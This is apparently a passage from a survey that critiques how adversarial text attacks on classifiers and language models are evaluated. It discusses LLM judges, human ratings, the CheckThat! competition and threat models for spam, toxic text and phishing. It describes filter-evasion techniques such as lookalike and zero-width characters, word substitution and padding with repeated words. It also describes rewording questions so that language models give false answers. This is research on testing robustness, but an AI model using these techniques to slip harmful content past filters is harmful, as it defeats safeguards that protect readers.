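Zhou and colleagues also used the small judge to guide the search. The judge scores each edited text before the attack queries the victim model. If the score is too low, the attack discards the text and tries another. This finds many more acceptable examples than filtering at the end. With a minimum score of 3, guided TextFooler succeeded on 58.0% of MR reviews and guided BAE on 54.0%, compared with 16.0% and 4.9% with filtering at the end.

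GPT-4 then checked the results. Averaged over four attacks on MR, the ordinary versions succeeded 86.2% of the time, with a revised rate of 25.6% when only the examples GPT-4 accepted were counted. With the judge inside the search and a minimum score of 3, the two rates were 52.3% and 37.8%. The guided attacks therefore produced about 50% more valid examples, and the valid share of successful examples rose from 30% to 72%. Requiring a Universal Sentence Encoder score of 0.90 instead of using the judge cut the revised rate to 12.9%. However, the judge slowed the attacks, raising the average time to produce one successful example from 2.9 to 34.1 seconds.

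GPT-4 is a poor choice of evaluator for this test because the small judge model was trained on its scores, so any errors the judge learned from GPT-4 will go unnoticed. Some of the printed examples also look worse than the figures suggest. With the judge in place, TextFooler did replace "greatest" in "the greatest movie ever" with "noblest" instead of "worst". But BAE changed a complaint that a show "really wasn't worth seeing" to "almost wasn't needed seeing", and Zhou and colleagues present this as an example of improved quality.

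On IMDB, guided BAE succeeded more often with a minimum score of 4 (57.5%) than with a minimum of 3 (47.9%), although a stricter rule should make an attack harder. Chance may partly explain this, because Zhou and colleagues ran TinyLlama at a high temperature, which makes its answers vary between runs. This variation helps an attacker, who can keep submitting similar texts until one happens to score well.

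### A competition in which people overruled the automatic score

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in adversarial examples, held as part of a set of shared tasks on misinformation. Six teams edited texts to fool classifiers that detect biased news, propaganda, false claims, rumours and COVID-19 misinformation. The victim models for each task were an LSTM, BERT and a RoBERTa model made more robust by training on BERT-Attack's examples.

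The ranking used the BODEGA score, which comes from *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023). For each text it multiplies three numbers:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the classifier changed its answer and 0 otherwise. Semantic similarity is the BLEURT score, limited to between 0 and 1. Character similarity is based on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. The organisers multiply the three scores for each text and average the results over all texts.

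Character similarity can favour an edit that reverses a review's meaning over one that preserves it. Changing "best" to "worst" takes three character edits and changing it to "top" takes four, so "worst" gets a slightly higher similarity score, which BLEURT has to offset.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that one of the teams developed for the competition. The attack replaces words with suggestions from RoBERTa or deletes them, and keeps several partly edited texts at each step. On the fact-checking task, it fooled the hardened RoBERTa essentially every time, with an average semantic similarity of 0.84, a character similarity of 0.97 and a BODEGA score of 0.82. The semantic score was the highest of the four attacks compared.

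Human annotators then read a sample of the team's successful examples, 96% of them from that same setting. They found that 7% preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense, which was the worst result of any team.

Fazla and colleagues blame RoBERTa's suggestions for most of the changed meanings and suspect that deleted words caused much of the nonsense. The way the attack picks its final text probably inflated the automatic score as well. The attack collects several versions that fool the classifier and submits the one that BLEURT rates most similar to the original. BLEURT also produces the reported similarity score, which is therefore the highest of several.

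The organisers chose the fact-checking task for human evaluation because small edits there can easily change the meaning. BeamAttack may preserve meaning better in long news articles. But OpenFact, the team of Lewoniewski and colleagues, had a similar result in the same competition. Its automatic scores were good, but human raters judged that only 11% of its examples preserved the meaning.

Human raters judged other teams' examples more favourably. The organisers' data page, *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, lists 318 examples that preserved the meaning, 246 that changed it and 116 that made no sense. These add up to 680, although the overview describes a sample of 600. If BeamAttack's team and OpenFact contributed 100 examples each, about 300 of the remaining 480 (62%) preserved the meaning.

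The SINAI team came last in the automatic ranking, but the annotators ranked it high. The team replaced letters with lookalikes, such as the digit 1 for a lowercase L, which a reader hardly notices. The automatic score also depends on how often an attack succeeds, while the annotators saw only successful attacks, so SINAI may have come last mainly because it fooled the classifiers less often.

Two people annotated each example, one from the organisers and one from a competing team, and a third person settled disagreements. Agreement between the two annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. No judge can agree closely with everyone when people differ this much, so researchers should compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other.

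### Language models that choose the words

Language models can also produce the edits. Their suggestions should be better than a masked language model's, because a researcher can prompt them for synonyms instead of likely words. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents LLM-Attack, which prompts ChatGLM-Pro for 15 synonyms of a word as used in a given sentence. It adds the usual similarity and part-of-speech checks and does not replace names or pronouns. The table gives success rates against BERT. In the last two rows, the older attacks use LLM-Attack's constraints.

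| Attack | MR | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original constraints | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| TextFooler, same constraints | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| BAE, same constraints | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |

Two people then evaluated the examples. They correctly labelled 89.1% of LLM-Attack's texts, 78.3% of TextFooler's and 77.2% of BAE's, compared with 90.2% of the originals. They thought a computer had altered 13.0% of LLM-Attack's texts, 56.5% of TextFooler's and 39.1% of BAE's. GPT-4 also preferred LLM-Attack's versions when asked which read most naturally.

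The sample was small. The published percentages are all consistent with 46 texts per attack and two answers per text. LLM-Attack's 89.1% would then be 82 of 92 answers, one fewer than for the original texts. The texts may also have been easy, since the researchers seem to have used only those on which all three attacks had succeeded. Still, the differences in suspicion are too large to dismiss, and the older attacks had the same constraints. Better candidate words apparently make better examples, although LLM-Attack succeeds less often than TextFooler.

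A later study, *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), uses language models to attack the kind of classifiers in the CheckThat! competition, including the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma. It limits the number of queries to make the test more realistic. It evaluates the attacks with the BODEGA score, on which BeamAttack scored so highly.

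### A checker that accepts too much

In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) use one language model to reword multiple-choice questions and another to check the edits. They look for rewordings that make a language model pick a wrong option and give a false explanation for it. In their example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" becomes "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" They require the two questions to be equivalent. They argue that similarity is the wrong requirement because "24 = 3p" is very similar to "24 = 2p" but has a different answer.

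The search repeats three steps.

1. A small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, proposes several rewordings of the current question.
2. The program keeps those that make the chosen wrong answer more probable than the best rewording so far.
3. A larger model, GPT-4.1-Mini, compares each survivor with the original question. It accepts the rewording only if each question implies the other, nothing essential is added or missing, the meaning is the same and the correct answer has not changed.

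With 30 attempts per question, Qwen-2.5-7B gave at least one wrong answer with a false explanation on 10.2% of the original questions and 36.9% of the reworded ones. For Llama-3-8B, the shares were 63.5% and 81.2%. Liang and colleagues report an equivalence error of zero, but this result was guaranteed because they measured the error with GPT-4.1-Mini after removing every rewording it had classified as not equivalent.

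When GPT-4.1-Mini was compared with two human annotators, its recall was 1.0 against both, meaning that it accepted every pair that either annotator considered equivalent. Its precision was 0.774 against one annotator and 0.677 against the other, so 23% of the pairs it accepted were not equivalent according to the first annotator, and 32% according to the second.

The published figures are all consistent with a sample of 52 pairs, of which GPT-4.1-Mini accepted 31. One annotator agreed with it on 24 of those 31, and the other on 21. Because there are so few pairs, the 95% confidence intervals for its precision are wide, from about 60% to 89% against the first annotator and from 50% to 81% against the second.

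Liang and colleagues consider the agreement reasonably strong and the checker fit for use. But its mistakes are to accept bad rewordings, which credits the attack with successes that never happened. This is more harmful than rejecting good rewordings, which makes the attack look weaker than it is. The checker's precision also depends on how many of the candidates are equivalent. By the first annotator's standard, GPT-4.1-Mini accepted 7 of the 28 pairs that were not equivalent, or 25%. If only one candidate in five were equivalent, it would accept 200 equivalent and 200 non-equivalent candidates out of every 1,000, and its precision would fall to 50%.

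The claim that SECA's rewordings contain almost no errors of meaning does not hold up, but the paper's main finding probably does. If between 68% and 77% of the successes against Qwen were valid, the success rate would be between 25% and 29%, still well above the 10.2% for the original questions.

### Entailment in both directions

Entailment models, which learn from datasets like SNLI and MultiNLI, can check whether each text implies the other. They are smaller than chat models and take less compute to run. The check must run in both directions. "A girl is running" implies "a kid is running", but not the reverse, so a one-way test would let an attacker replace "girl" with "kid" or "kid" with "girl", depending on which direction it checked. A two-way test should reject both changes.

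Alkaeed and colleagues applied such a test to medical exam questions. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 200 questions in ten ways each, for example by expanding abbreviations or changing clinical terms to everyday ones. With p as the original question and p′ as the rewritten one, an entailment model had to find

P(p implies p′) ≥ 0.85 and P(p′ implies p) ≥ 0.85

and a low probability of contradiction in both directions. A rewrite passed if two of three entailment models accepted it, and 1,776 of the 2,000 did.

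The language models GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, a medical model, then judged the 1,776 remaining rewrites, as did a clinician who had not seen the models' verdicts. The models rejected 23 and the clinician rejected 15. The clinician later reviewed the models' 23 rejections, reinstated eight and confirmed 15. If those 15 are the same ones the clinician had rejected before, as the totals suggest, the models caught every bad rewrite but also rejected eight good ones. SECA's checker made the opposite mistake of accepting bad rewrites.

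The judges and the clinician agreed on 1,768 of 1,776 rewrites (99.5%), but a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with the clinician on 1,761 (99.2%). There were only 15 bad rewrites to test whether the judges can recognise one. The rewrites were also much milder than adversarial examples, since GPT-4o-mini had instructions to preserve every clinical fact and no program was searching for versions that fool a model. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the same judges would do on TextFooler's output.

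The entailment threshold also depends on the judges, because Alkaeed and colleagues chose 0.85 by looking at how many rewrites the two language models accepted at different settings. TextFooler fooled BERT on SNLI, which is a reason to doubt that similar models can reliably check word substitutions.

### Judging the label

Asking a judge to label the edited text is simpler than asking whether two texts mean the same thing. For LBA, their attack for settings with few queries, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the edited texts and counted how often its answer matched the original label. They also asked ten volunteers to label 50 examples per attack from each of two datasets. The table compares the share of matching labels.

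| Attack | MR, GPT-4o | MR, people | IMDB, GPT-4o | IMDB, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

GPT-4o and the volunteers never differ by more than about four percentage points, and both rank HLA as the worst attack and LBA as the best. But the volunteers read different texts, which came from attacks with about twice as many queries. More queries usually improve quality, so part of the agreement may be luck. As with Zhou and colleagues' totals, matching percentages don't prove that GPT-4o and the volunteers got the same reviews wrong.

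With those reservations, this comparison is the most encouraging for replacing human raters. Sentiment is an easy task for a large model, and GPT-4o matched the label of 91.5% of the unedited MR reviews. Its results are also less favorable to LBA than Guo and colleagues' description of the attack as preserving the original semantics. On MR, the share of matching labels fell by 25 percentage points after LBA's edits, and LBA led TextHoaxer by 0.1 points.

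The second question, whether GPT-4o "fully understood" the text, is harder to interpret. It "fully understood" 68.0% of LBA's IMDB examples and 38.0% of its MR examples. Guo and colleagues take full understanding as a sign that a text is fluent and its edits are hard to detect, but a model may also fully understand a clumsy sentence. The figures also lack a baseline from the original texts.

### Was there anything to judge?

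A judge can also score well because the texts barely differ. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) guards against this by pairing the judge with edit distance. The tool, from IBM Research, applies one of 68 small changes to a text, such as typos, extra spaces, synonyms or paraphrases, so that researchers can test how sensitive language models are to them. Llama-3.3-70B judged whether 313 altered texts kept their original meaning, while edit distance measured how much of the surface text had changed.

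The combination works because the two measures are only weakly related, with a rank correlation of −0.37. Sentence-vector similarity would have added less because its correlation with the judge was 0.57. The judge accepted all the changes to formatting and 74% of those to words, but only 15% of a set of changes designed to alter the content.

A large edit distance shows that two texts differ enough for the judge's decision to be nontrivial, but not that the decision is correct. In one of Tran's examples, a paraphrasing step rewrote "What is the capital of France" as a question that begins "Why did the capital of France", and the judge ruled that the two mean the same. The edit distance for that pair is substantial, so the edit-distance check does not flag the error. Tran reports no human ratings and acknowledges that all the pairs come from six source texts. Llama-3.3-70B judged each pair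 three times, but repeated answers at temperature zero are nearly always identical and add little information.

### When one model family attacks, judges and is tested

In SECA's experiments, GPT-4.1-Nano generates the rewordings and is also one of the models under attack. GPT-4.1-Mini checks the rewordings, and GPT-4.1 judges whether the resulting explanation is false. Alkaeed and colleagues use a version of MedLLaMA3 both as a judge and as one of the 16 models they test. Using the same or related models in these different roles causes several problems.

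An attack that keeps trying candidates until its judge accepts one will find the judge's mistakes, as TFAdjusted did with LanguageTool. This happens even if the judge comes from a different model family. A judge's accuracy on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the attack's final examples.

Related models may also miss the same errors. If a proposer drops a condition from the question when rewording it, a checker trained by the same company on similar data may fail to detect the omission. None of these studies measured how often that happens. A simple way to measure it would be to compare a checker from the same family with one from another family on pairs that people have labelled. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to evaluate ChatGLM-Pro's synonyms, so their proposer and checker at least came from different companies.

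Results are hardest to interpret when the same model is both judge and victim. Suppose GPT-4o labels a review positive and its edited version negative. If GPT-4o is the victim, researchers assume the correct label is still positive and count the attack as successful. If it is the judge, they take its new answer as evidence that the edit changed the correct label and count the example as invalid. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o models in both roles, though on different texts. The judge rated examples made to fool BERT, and a GPT-4o mini model was the victim in a separate test, where the attacks succeeded on 71.7% of the MR reviews. Either interpretation can be right, depending on the text, but researchers can't tell which from GPT-4o's answer alone.

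A judge that compares meanings can also miss a real change in meaning that the victim model responded to correctly. Morris's second-order examples caused sentence encoders to make this mistake, and a language model can make it too.

People can estimate how often the judge wrongly accepts an example by rating a random sample of the final examples it accepted. With 100 examples and a precision near 77%, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. Ratings of ordinary paraphrases, or of candidates from before the search began, cannot replace that sample, because the search changes which of the judge's mistakes end up in the results.

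## Does an attack need to preserve meaning or look natural?

Researchers have to decide what to ask the people or language models that rate an edited text. They disagree about whether an attack fails if the text loses part of its meaning or looks altered, largely because they have different uses for adversarial examples in mind.

### Rules that follow from the attacker

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that security research should start from a real system, a person who wants to defeat it and the options that person has. They define an adversarial example as any input designed to cause a mistake, even if it isn't an edited version of another input. Image researchers usually took a random picture from a dataset and limited how far its pixels could change, but Gilmer and colleagues found that hardly any had derived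 this rule from a real threat. They describe five possible rules instead, mostly with examples from images, video and audio.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| An edit that nobody can tell from the original | No convincing example found |
| Any edit that keeps the content of a given original | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Anything that looks like a genuine input | A banned person's disguise, with guards watching the entrance |
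| Anything that contains the required content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

People who watch the illegal stream will put up with cropping or a large border, because they want the attacker to succeed. Subtle changes might keep the stream online for longer, but they are not essential.

A spammer has no fixed original to preserve and can write another advertisement. In the simplest version, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unedited inputs and waits for a mistake. If a filter misses 1% of spam and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 different messages gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A defence that resists small edits but raises the ordinary error rate to 2% would increase that chance to 87%.

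One of the authors, Ian Goodfellow, partly disagrees. He argues that the number of mistakes often matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, so the right balance depends on how common attackers are. In one comparison of image classifiers, a model trained to resist small changes was preferable to an ordinary one only if attackers using such changes were present at least 7.1% of the time.

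### The spammer's case

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument about text. They distinguish four uses for adversarial examples, which are exposing security problems, testing how models cope with varied inputs, explaining models' decisions and adding training data. They say most attack papers claim to expose security problems but do not study realistic attackers. Only three of the 11 papers they surveyed included a task with an obvious attacker, such as detecting fake news or hate speech.

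Someone who posts abuse wants it to pass the filter with the insult intact, and has little reason to hide the edits. They probably can't see the filter's confidence scores or make hundreds of queries. Chen and colleagues therefore prioritise fooling the filter, keeping the harmful message and using few queries, and treat small edits and good English as secondary. In their example, PWWS replaced a swear word with "bally" and "place" with "topographic", which removed much of the offence. Putting a space inside the swear word would have kept the offence.

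Their benchmark, Advbench, contains two datasets for each of five tasks: detecting misinformation, deceptive product reviews, toxic comments, spam and sensitive information. (A later collection of harmful requests to chatbots has the same name.) Their attack, ROCKET, adds distracting words to the beginning or end of a text. It then edits randomly chosen words by inserting a space or a stray character, or by deleting, swapping or replacing letters. It stops when the filter changes its decision or the attack reaches its limit.

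The table shows results for attacks on a BERT filter for toxic text, where the attacker sees only the filter's decisions. DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack, appears at two strengths. The success rates and queries are for hateful and offensive tweets. For the last column, three annotators rated 100 pairs of texts per attack on a scale from 0 (none of the harmful meaning remains) to 2 (all of it does). These pairs came from both toxic datasets.

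| Attack | Success | Queries per text | Harmful meaning kept (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| SememePSO | 66.9% | 233 | 0.69 |
| DeepWordBug, mild | 56.4% | 21 | 1.45 |
| DeepWordBug, strong | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

ROCKET preserved the insults almost perfectly, but its edits were obvious. For toxic comments, it is set to add 180 copies of the word "peace" to the end. The tweets average 14 words, so more than nine tenths of a typical edited tweet is "peace". The edits also lowered perplexity by about 98%. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because language models were trained on a lot of similar informal text, but repetition is a simpler explanation, since a word repeated many times in a row is easy to predict.

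The attack did much worse on spam, the standard example of a message that only has to get past a filter. It succeeded on 1.1% of the texts in one spam dataset and 6.5% in the other, and no other attack exceeded 2.2% on either. This hardly shows that crude edits defeat spam filters, though a spammer who sends millions of emails might be satisfied with 6.5%.

ROCKET's query counts also leave out the testing a real attacker would need to do, since Chen and colleagues chose the distracting words and the number of copies partly by how well the attack performed. They report that an existing defence restored only 13% of ROCKET's successful tweets, compared with 85% of TextFooler's. But that defence looks for rare words that have replaced common ones, so it was unlikely to stop an attack that adds words. A rule that deletes long repetitions might do much better.

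Their argument against unnecessary restrictions does not depend on ROCKET. Not everyone accepted the argument, and a year later Raina and Gales still described imperceptibility as necessary. Other researchers do test attacks on security tasks. For example, *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) tests attacks on six deep-learning spam detectors using three real-world datasets.

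### When the reader has to believe it

Dyrmishi and colleagues consider the same kinds of attacker but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Fake news and phishing emails have to get past software and then persuade a person. If the edits remove the false claim, the attack achieves nothing, and if they make the text look computer-generated, the reader may ignore it. One fake news item that had fooled a detector contained the name "Donald Hobo", which would make most readers doubt the rest.

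Chen and colleagues agree that the harmful message must survive, and they concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. The remaining disagreement is over how much naturalness an attacker should give up to pass the filter. For a phishing email,

chance of success = chance of passing the filter × chance that the reader acts on it

If a well-written email passes 5% of the time and 2% of its readers click the link, it succeeds 0.10% of the time. A clumsy version that passes 50% of the time but persuades only 0.1% of its readers succeeds 0.05% of the time, so the well-written one is better. If the clumsy version persuaded 0.3% of its readers, it would succeed 0.15% of the time and be better.

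Neither study measured the second factor. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people about film and customer reviews, not phishing emails. Chen and colleagues' annotators judged only whether the harmful meaning remained. Readers in the first study suspected most of the adversarial texts, but they were answering a survey about altered text, so their suspicion is a poor estimate of how many people would ignore a real message.

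Some attacks don't need to look natural. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally shared PDF, whose readers know that someone has altered it to avoid detection and don't care as long as the meaning is intact. Such an attack has to preserve more than the text's label, because a pirated textbook that is still recognisably about chemistry is useless if the edits have changed the instructions. An insult can also hurt its target even if the spelling shows that the sender was avoiding a filter.

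Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the use and the threat model. They ask researchers to say which system an attack targets and to justify their criteria on that basis. None of the nine attacks they tested was best on every measure, so different attackers could reasonably choose different attacks.

### Misspellings and invisible characters

Misspellings break the rules of English but often leave the message easy to read. Spammers had been using them to avoid filters for years when Zhang and colleagues argued in 2019 that such attacks would not work well against real systems, because people and grammar checkers easily notice the errors. Gilmer and colleagues praise Sculley and colleagues for designing a spam filter, in an earlier study, to withstand this trick, although the filter could not stop every possible attack.

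Lookalike characters preserve meaning far better than word substitutions. Przybyła and colleagues report that in the 2024 CheckThat! competition, annotators found the meaning intact in 99% of the sampled examples from SINAI, the team that relied on lookalikes, and in 96% from a team that combined them with word substitutions. The figures for OpenFact and BeamAttack's team were far lower. On fact-checking, SINAI's attack fooled BERT 97% of the time and the hardened RoBERTa 50%.

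The annotators judged meaning, though, not whether they would trust the text. Przybyła and colleagues point out that readers may refuse to engage with a message that contains oddly shaped letters. Invisible characters, such as a zero-width space, avoid this problem because they change the classifier's input but normally not what appears on the screen. They are an exception to the claim that people can perceive every change to text. Software can remove many of them before classification, so attacks that use them may test how a system prepares its input more than how well its classifier understands language.

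### What each purpose requires

Which properties matter depends on how someone wants to use the examples. In the table, "message" means the content the attacker wants to deliver, which may be only part of the text's meaning.

| Purpose | Message kept | Label kept | Correct grammar | Naturalness | Few edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evading a spam filter | Yes | Yes | No | Helpful | No |
| Spreading false news | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
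| Testing a classifier's reliability | No | Yes, or corrected | Depends on its real inputs | Depends on its real inputs | Helpful |
| Adding training data | No | Yes, or corrected | No | Helpful | No |
| Certifying robustness | No | Yes, for every permitted text | No | No | Usually |

A spammer needs to keep the offer and the link but can change everything else in the email. With those two intact, the email is still spam, so its label is still correct. Better English may bring more replies, but an advertisement with broken grammar can still be delivered.

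When an attack edits a false news article, the claim must remain recognisable and false, because correcting it would also change the article's correct label. The article should look as if a person wrote it, but it doesn't need to resemble the original closely, because readers never see the two side by side. Correct grammar matters more in text that imitates a newspaper than in a social media post.

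Researchers testing a classifier's reliability need texts whose correct labels they know. They have no message to deliver, so they can use an edit that changes the label if they record the new one. Whether the texts should be grammatical and natural depends on what the classifier will receive. A test for customer reviews should include typos, but developers would probably learn little about ordinary customers from "impossibly engineered circumstances." Small edits make it easier to see which change caused an error.

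Researchers disagree more about training data. Chen and colleagues consider small edits important because training examples should be of high quality. Zhang and colleagues, however, accept misspelled and ungrammatical examples, but only when the aim is to make a model more robust. The second view seems more accurate, since a model can still learn something from a heavily edited text if its label is right. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested this in text classification, botnet detection and malware classification. Unrealistic examples that take little compute to generate helped models resist realistic attacks only under certain conditions.

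Nobody can read every text that a robustness certificate covers, so researchers need a rule that makes the correct label predictable, such as a limit on the number of edits or a list of approved synonyms. Gilmer and colleagues describe the distance limit in image research as a way to extend a known label to nearby inputs. But if the certificate covers a version that replaces "best" with "worst", it may guarantee a wrong answer.

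A limit on edits also leaves out larger changes that are harmless. Gilmer and colleagues took the digit classifier then most resistant to small pixel changes and altered only the background, leaving the digits readable. Its accuracy under this attack was zero. Drawing a random line across the image also caused errors, after a median of six attempts.

### Shouldn't a model handle odd text anyway?

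Researchers often defend unnatural examples by arguing that a good model should cope with them. Gilmer and colleagues also consider mistakes found by an attack worth removing, even if no real attacker would exploit them. Tran argues that real inputs contain typos and other changes, so tests on clean text overstate how robust language models are.

A classifier that mislabels unnatural text is still wrong if people agree on the label. Praise for a film's "clever smithereens" is bad English but still praise, so a classifier that calls it negative has made a mistake. The odd wording may make that mistake less likely to occur in practice.

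The reply fails when people can't agree on a label, because there may be no correct answer to judge the model against. It also fails when they agree that an edit has reversed the review's meaning, since the model should then change its answer.

A filter could also reasonably hold odd text for review instead of classifying it. For example, it could hold a tweet that ends in 180 copies of "peace" without deciding whether the rest is hateful. A sentiment classifier could similarly decline to answer. Attack programs that accept only two labels don't count either response as correct.

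### Edits to prompts

Researchers face the same questions when they edit a language model's prompts, often to test how it performs with ordinary users. *Brittlebench* (2026) counts an edit as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt still contains the information needed to find it. This is closer to preserving the label than to preserving the full meaning. For the edits most likely to cause trouble, such as typos and deleted words, three expert annotators checked 35 samples for each combination of benchmark and edit.

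That check matters because deleting a word can remove part of the task. In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025), one deletion turns "a sentiment classification agent" into "a classification agent". The loss is harmless if the rest of the prompt mentions sentiment. Otherwise, the prompt no longer specifies what to classify, and a worse answer is not evidence of a weakness in the model.

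Models can also fail by keeping the same answer when an edit changes the meaning. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six leading models on programming tasks, with 11,853 generated answers. Some edits reversed a condition or swapped a unit, which changed the correct program, but fewer than half of the models adapted.

Prompts that ask for free text add another difficulty because many answers may be acceptable. *Position* (2025), a critique of adversarial research on language models, argues that these models have no single well-defined task to secure, which makes success harder to define and measure. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that evaluators have to compare whole distributions of possible responses. For example, if a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and an edit has no effect, one attempt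 at each version will still produce a correct answer to the original and a wrong answer to the edited version in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases. A researcher who counted these cases as successful attacks would be mistaking chance for an effect of the edit.
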